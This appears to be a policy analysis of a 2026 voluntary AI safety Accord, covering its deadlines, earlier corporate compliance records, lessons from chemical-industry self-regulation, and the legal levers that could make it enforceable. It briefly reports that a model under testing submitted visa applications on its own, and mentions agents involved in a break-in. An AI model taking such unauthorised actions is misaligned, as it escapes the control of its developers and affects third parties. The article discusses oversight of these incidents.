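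Under its charter, the group must plan for threats from AI while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture." Clayton had already rejected a coordinated slowdown, and he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the financial version of the Accord's four layers well.

A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The Force, which had not yet formally met, responded by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated." *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

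They did not name a penalty, and the Force cannot impose one. A developer that ignored it would break no federal law but would annoy officials such as Ferguson at the FTC and Hegseth at the Pentagon, who can use other laws against the developer.

On 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The president's council of science and technology advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, will write a report on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability." According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

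Two of the group's projects relate directly to the Accord. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on it, and Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). The FRONTIER Act would make some of these reports compulsory. Michael's system could begin sooner, but it would depend on companies reporting incidents that might embarrass them.

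### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December, Clayton, the three vice chairs and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met the six companies and agreed on five:

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
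| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict they must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if it finds a breach |

The last commitment is worded more weakly than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that a company "will aim" to have its committee meet. A company that planned the meeting for January and held it in April would arguably have kept that promise.

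Some companies will find the deadlines easy to meet. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, and Anthropic already gives embedded evaluators access to its work. SpaceX and Nvidia, whose main businesses are rockets and chips, might have to set up a safety committee and evaluator access for the first time.

The Accord requires only that an auditor be independent and external. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it involves no government license. A company might therefore satisfy the December commitment by hiring a large accounting firm with little experience of frontier models, a small consultancy that depends on the company for most of its income, or METR, which has investigated OpenAI's agents.

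The companies have until 31 January to set their minimum standards, a month after they are due to hire the auditors. Until then, an auditor may have nothing firm to measure a company against, and afterward it will be applying standards that the company wrote. The White House statement refers to "critical areas" that the controls should cover but does not define them, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

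It is also unclear how anyone outside the company would learn the results. Under the Accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The Accord doesn't specify what the company must publish or show the government, so the public might learn only that an audit had taken place.

Faisal also reports that the Force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group. The Forum would be an odd choice because, as of 2025, its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, and did not include the signatories Nvidia and xAI. The arrangement would also give an industry association a central role in defining compliance.

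### Did companies keep the promises of 2023?

The White House commitments of 2023 are the best evidence of whether companies will keep a voluntary promise like the Accord. Seven companies made the commitments at first, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Of the Accord's six signatories, only xAI had not joined them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

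The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This was among the most important promises, because a stolen model can't be recalled.

The researchers could score only what companies had made public, and a careful security team has good reasons not to publish its methods. A company that scored zero here may therefore still have protected its weights. A company could also describe an excellent policy and ignore it. The study measures how far outsiders could tell that companies were keeping their promises, rather than whether they kept them. It also can't show what the promises changed, because companies would have done some of this work anyway.

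Even with those limits, the result is discouraging for a system that relies on public trust, because two years after the first signings an informed outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. The researchers' main recommendation was that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. For model weights, an outside auditor could solve part of the problem by inspecting the security in private and publishing a conclusion. The Accord provides for the inspection but not for publishing the conclusion.

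### The record of the safety frameworks

The promise to publish frontier AI frameworks is a closer parallel to the Accord because it had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most leading developers did. xAI published a draft and said it would finish within about three months. It missed that May deadline and published the final version in August, and faced no penalty.

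That history supports a moderately hopeful forecast for 31 December. Companies tend to produce a document or make an appointment when the date is public and rivals are doing the same, though a few are late. Their record on the quality of what they produce has been weaker.

Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not quantified how much risk they would accept or said which model capabilities would make them pause development. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%.

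The grades depend on the criteria, and a developer could fairly reply that nobody knows how to calculate the risk of a new model the way engineers do for a bridge. The grades also cover only what the companies wrote, not what they did. But the 52% figure is hard to dismiss, because it means most developers were not yet doing things their competitors had shown to be possible.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants much stricter rules, asked a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety work. In its December 2025 index, the highest overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control systems smarter than people. The group's views may have influenced what it chose to measure, though the experts gave the grades.

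Companies have also been late in keeping promises about individual releases. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Because the commitments did not define when a model counted as released, both sides could defend their reading. The Accord also leaves terms undefined, which could lead to similar disputes.

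### What happened in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded in 1988 by requiring its members to join Responsible Care, a program of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. As with the Accord, the industry offered to supervise itself after an alarming failure had made new laws likely.

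In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of the program's members with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for what each plant made. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than nonmembers. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants in the program released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it.

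A company could therefore join and benefit from the program's reputation while doing less than its competitors. King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. During those years the association did not require outside inspections or publish each company's results, and it was not known to have expelled any member for noncompliance. It began requiring outside certification only in the 2000s.

Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants, according to a separate study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If that explanation is right, the Accord should do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of its model weights, than those that mainly hurt other people, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

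Researchers could measure this only because Congress had passed a law, also after Bhopal, that required plants to report their toxic emissions every year. Judged by the chemical companies' own statements, the program would have looked successful. No federal law requires frontier developers to report comparable facts, and the state incident reports will be mostly confidential, so outsiders might not be able to tell if the Accord turned out like Responsible Care.

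### How a voluntary promise can gain force

If one of the six companies has not hired an outside auditor by 1 January 2027, no official could fine it for that alone. But a broken promise can have consequences under other laws and contracts.

#### Consumer protection

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. Starting in 2000, American companies could choose to follow European privacy principles under the Safe Harbor program. The commission treated false claims of participation as deception and brought dozens of cases.

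The commission would find it hard to bring a case over a missing auditor if the company openly admitted it was late, because the company would not be misleading customers about its current practices. The case would be much stronger if the company advertised that it complied with the Accord, or claimed to have an auditor when it had none. Even then, the commission would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, and a first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine. Ferguson would also have to decide whether to act against a company over a pact that his own task force administers.

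State attorneys general can bring similar cases without waiting for the federal government. SB 53 gives California a more direct route. If a large developer included the Accord's audit commitment and deadline in its published framework, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for missing the deadline. The company could avoid this by leaving the Accord out of its framework.

#### Securities disclosure

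Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia sell shares to the public, so the law bars them from misleading investors about anything important. Vague aspirations rarely lead to liability, but specific claims about safety can. After an explosion killed 29 people at a West Virginia coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued the mine's owner, Massey Energy, for misrepresenting its safety record. The case settled for $265 million.

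A missed auditor deadline would probably be too minor to affect Alphabet's share price, and investors would struggle to prove a loss. It could matter more for Anthropic, which has been preparing to sell shares. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the company's filing without proving intent to deceive. The legal protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong also doesn't cover a company's first public offering. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to describe its progress under the Accord accurately, although the law wouldn't punish the delay itself.

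The board committees may also expose directors to shareholder lawsuits. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, who had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. A director who ignored an auditor's warning about a model would be easier to sue than one who never received it. Such suits seldom succeed, though, and shareholders can bring them only after a disaster.

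#### Procurement

Federal agencies could write the Accord's commitments into their contracts. An agency could then end a contract with a company that had no auditor. If the company had knowingly claimed to have one to get paid, the government could sue for triple damages under the False Claims Act. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal customers.

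This may be the administration's quickest route, since it needs no new statute. It would work best on a company that wants government business and has close rivals, and worst on one whose product the agency cannot easily replace. The Pentagon has already been moving its work off Anthropic's models, so threatening to end contracts there would have little effect on Anthropic. No public contract terms are known to require compliance with the Accord.

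#### Insurance and lawsuits

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that has no outside auditor, or charge it more. It can also try to cancel a policy if the company lied on its application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had falsely claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to give up the policy.

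The nuclear industry relies on this kind of pressure. American plant operators inspect one another through an institute they founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and their mutual insurer considers the results. But AI developers have less to lose from an insurer's refusal, because many insurers are reluctant to cover them and the richest companies can pay for their own losses.

Insurers' interest also depends on how often courts hold developers responsible. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. In a negligence case, a jury could hear that a developer had promised to hire an auditor but did not. The developer would find that awkward to explain, particularly if the other five companies had met the date, though it would not prove carelessness. Anthropic warns investors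 in its draft prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

#### Later codification

Congress could turn the Accord into a statute, a step foreseen in its text. Such a law would not normally punish a company for missing a 2026 deadline, since courts presume that new duties apply only once a law takes effect. But Trahan and Cantwell could cite a missed deadline as evidence that public promises were not enough, while a full set of well-run audits would help Republicans who think the industry can police itself.

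To make the four layers enforceable, lawmakers would have to specify who may audit, against which standard, by when, and who sees the results. The signatories left these points open, but the FRONTIER Act already covers most of them for very large developers. Trump could still veto the act, although it is a more detailed version of a structure he signed himself.
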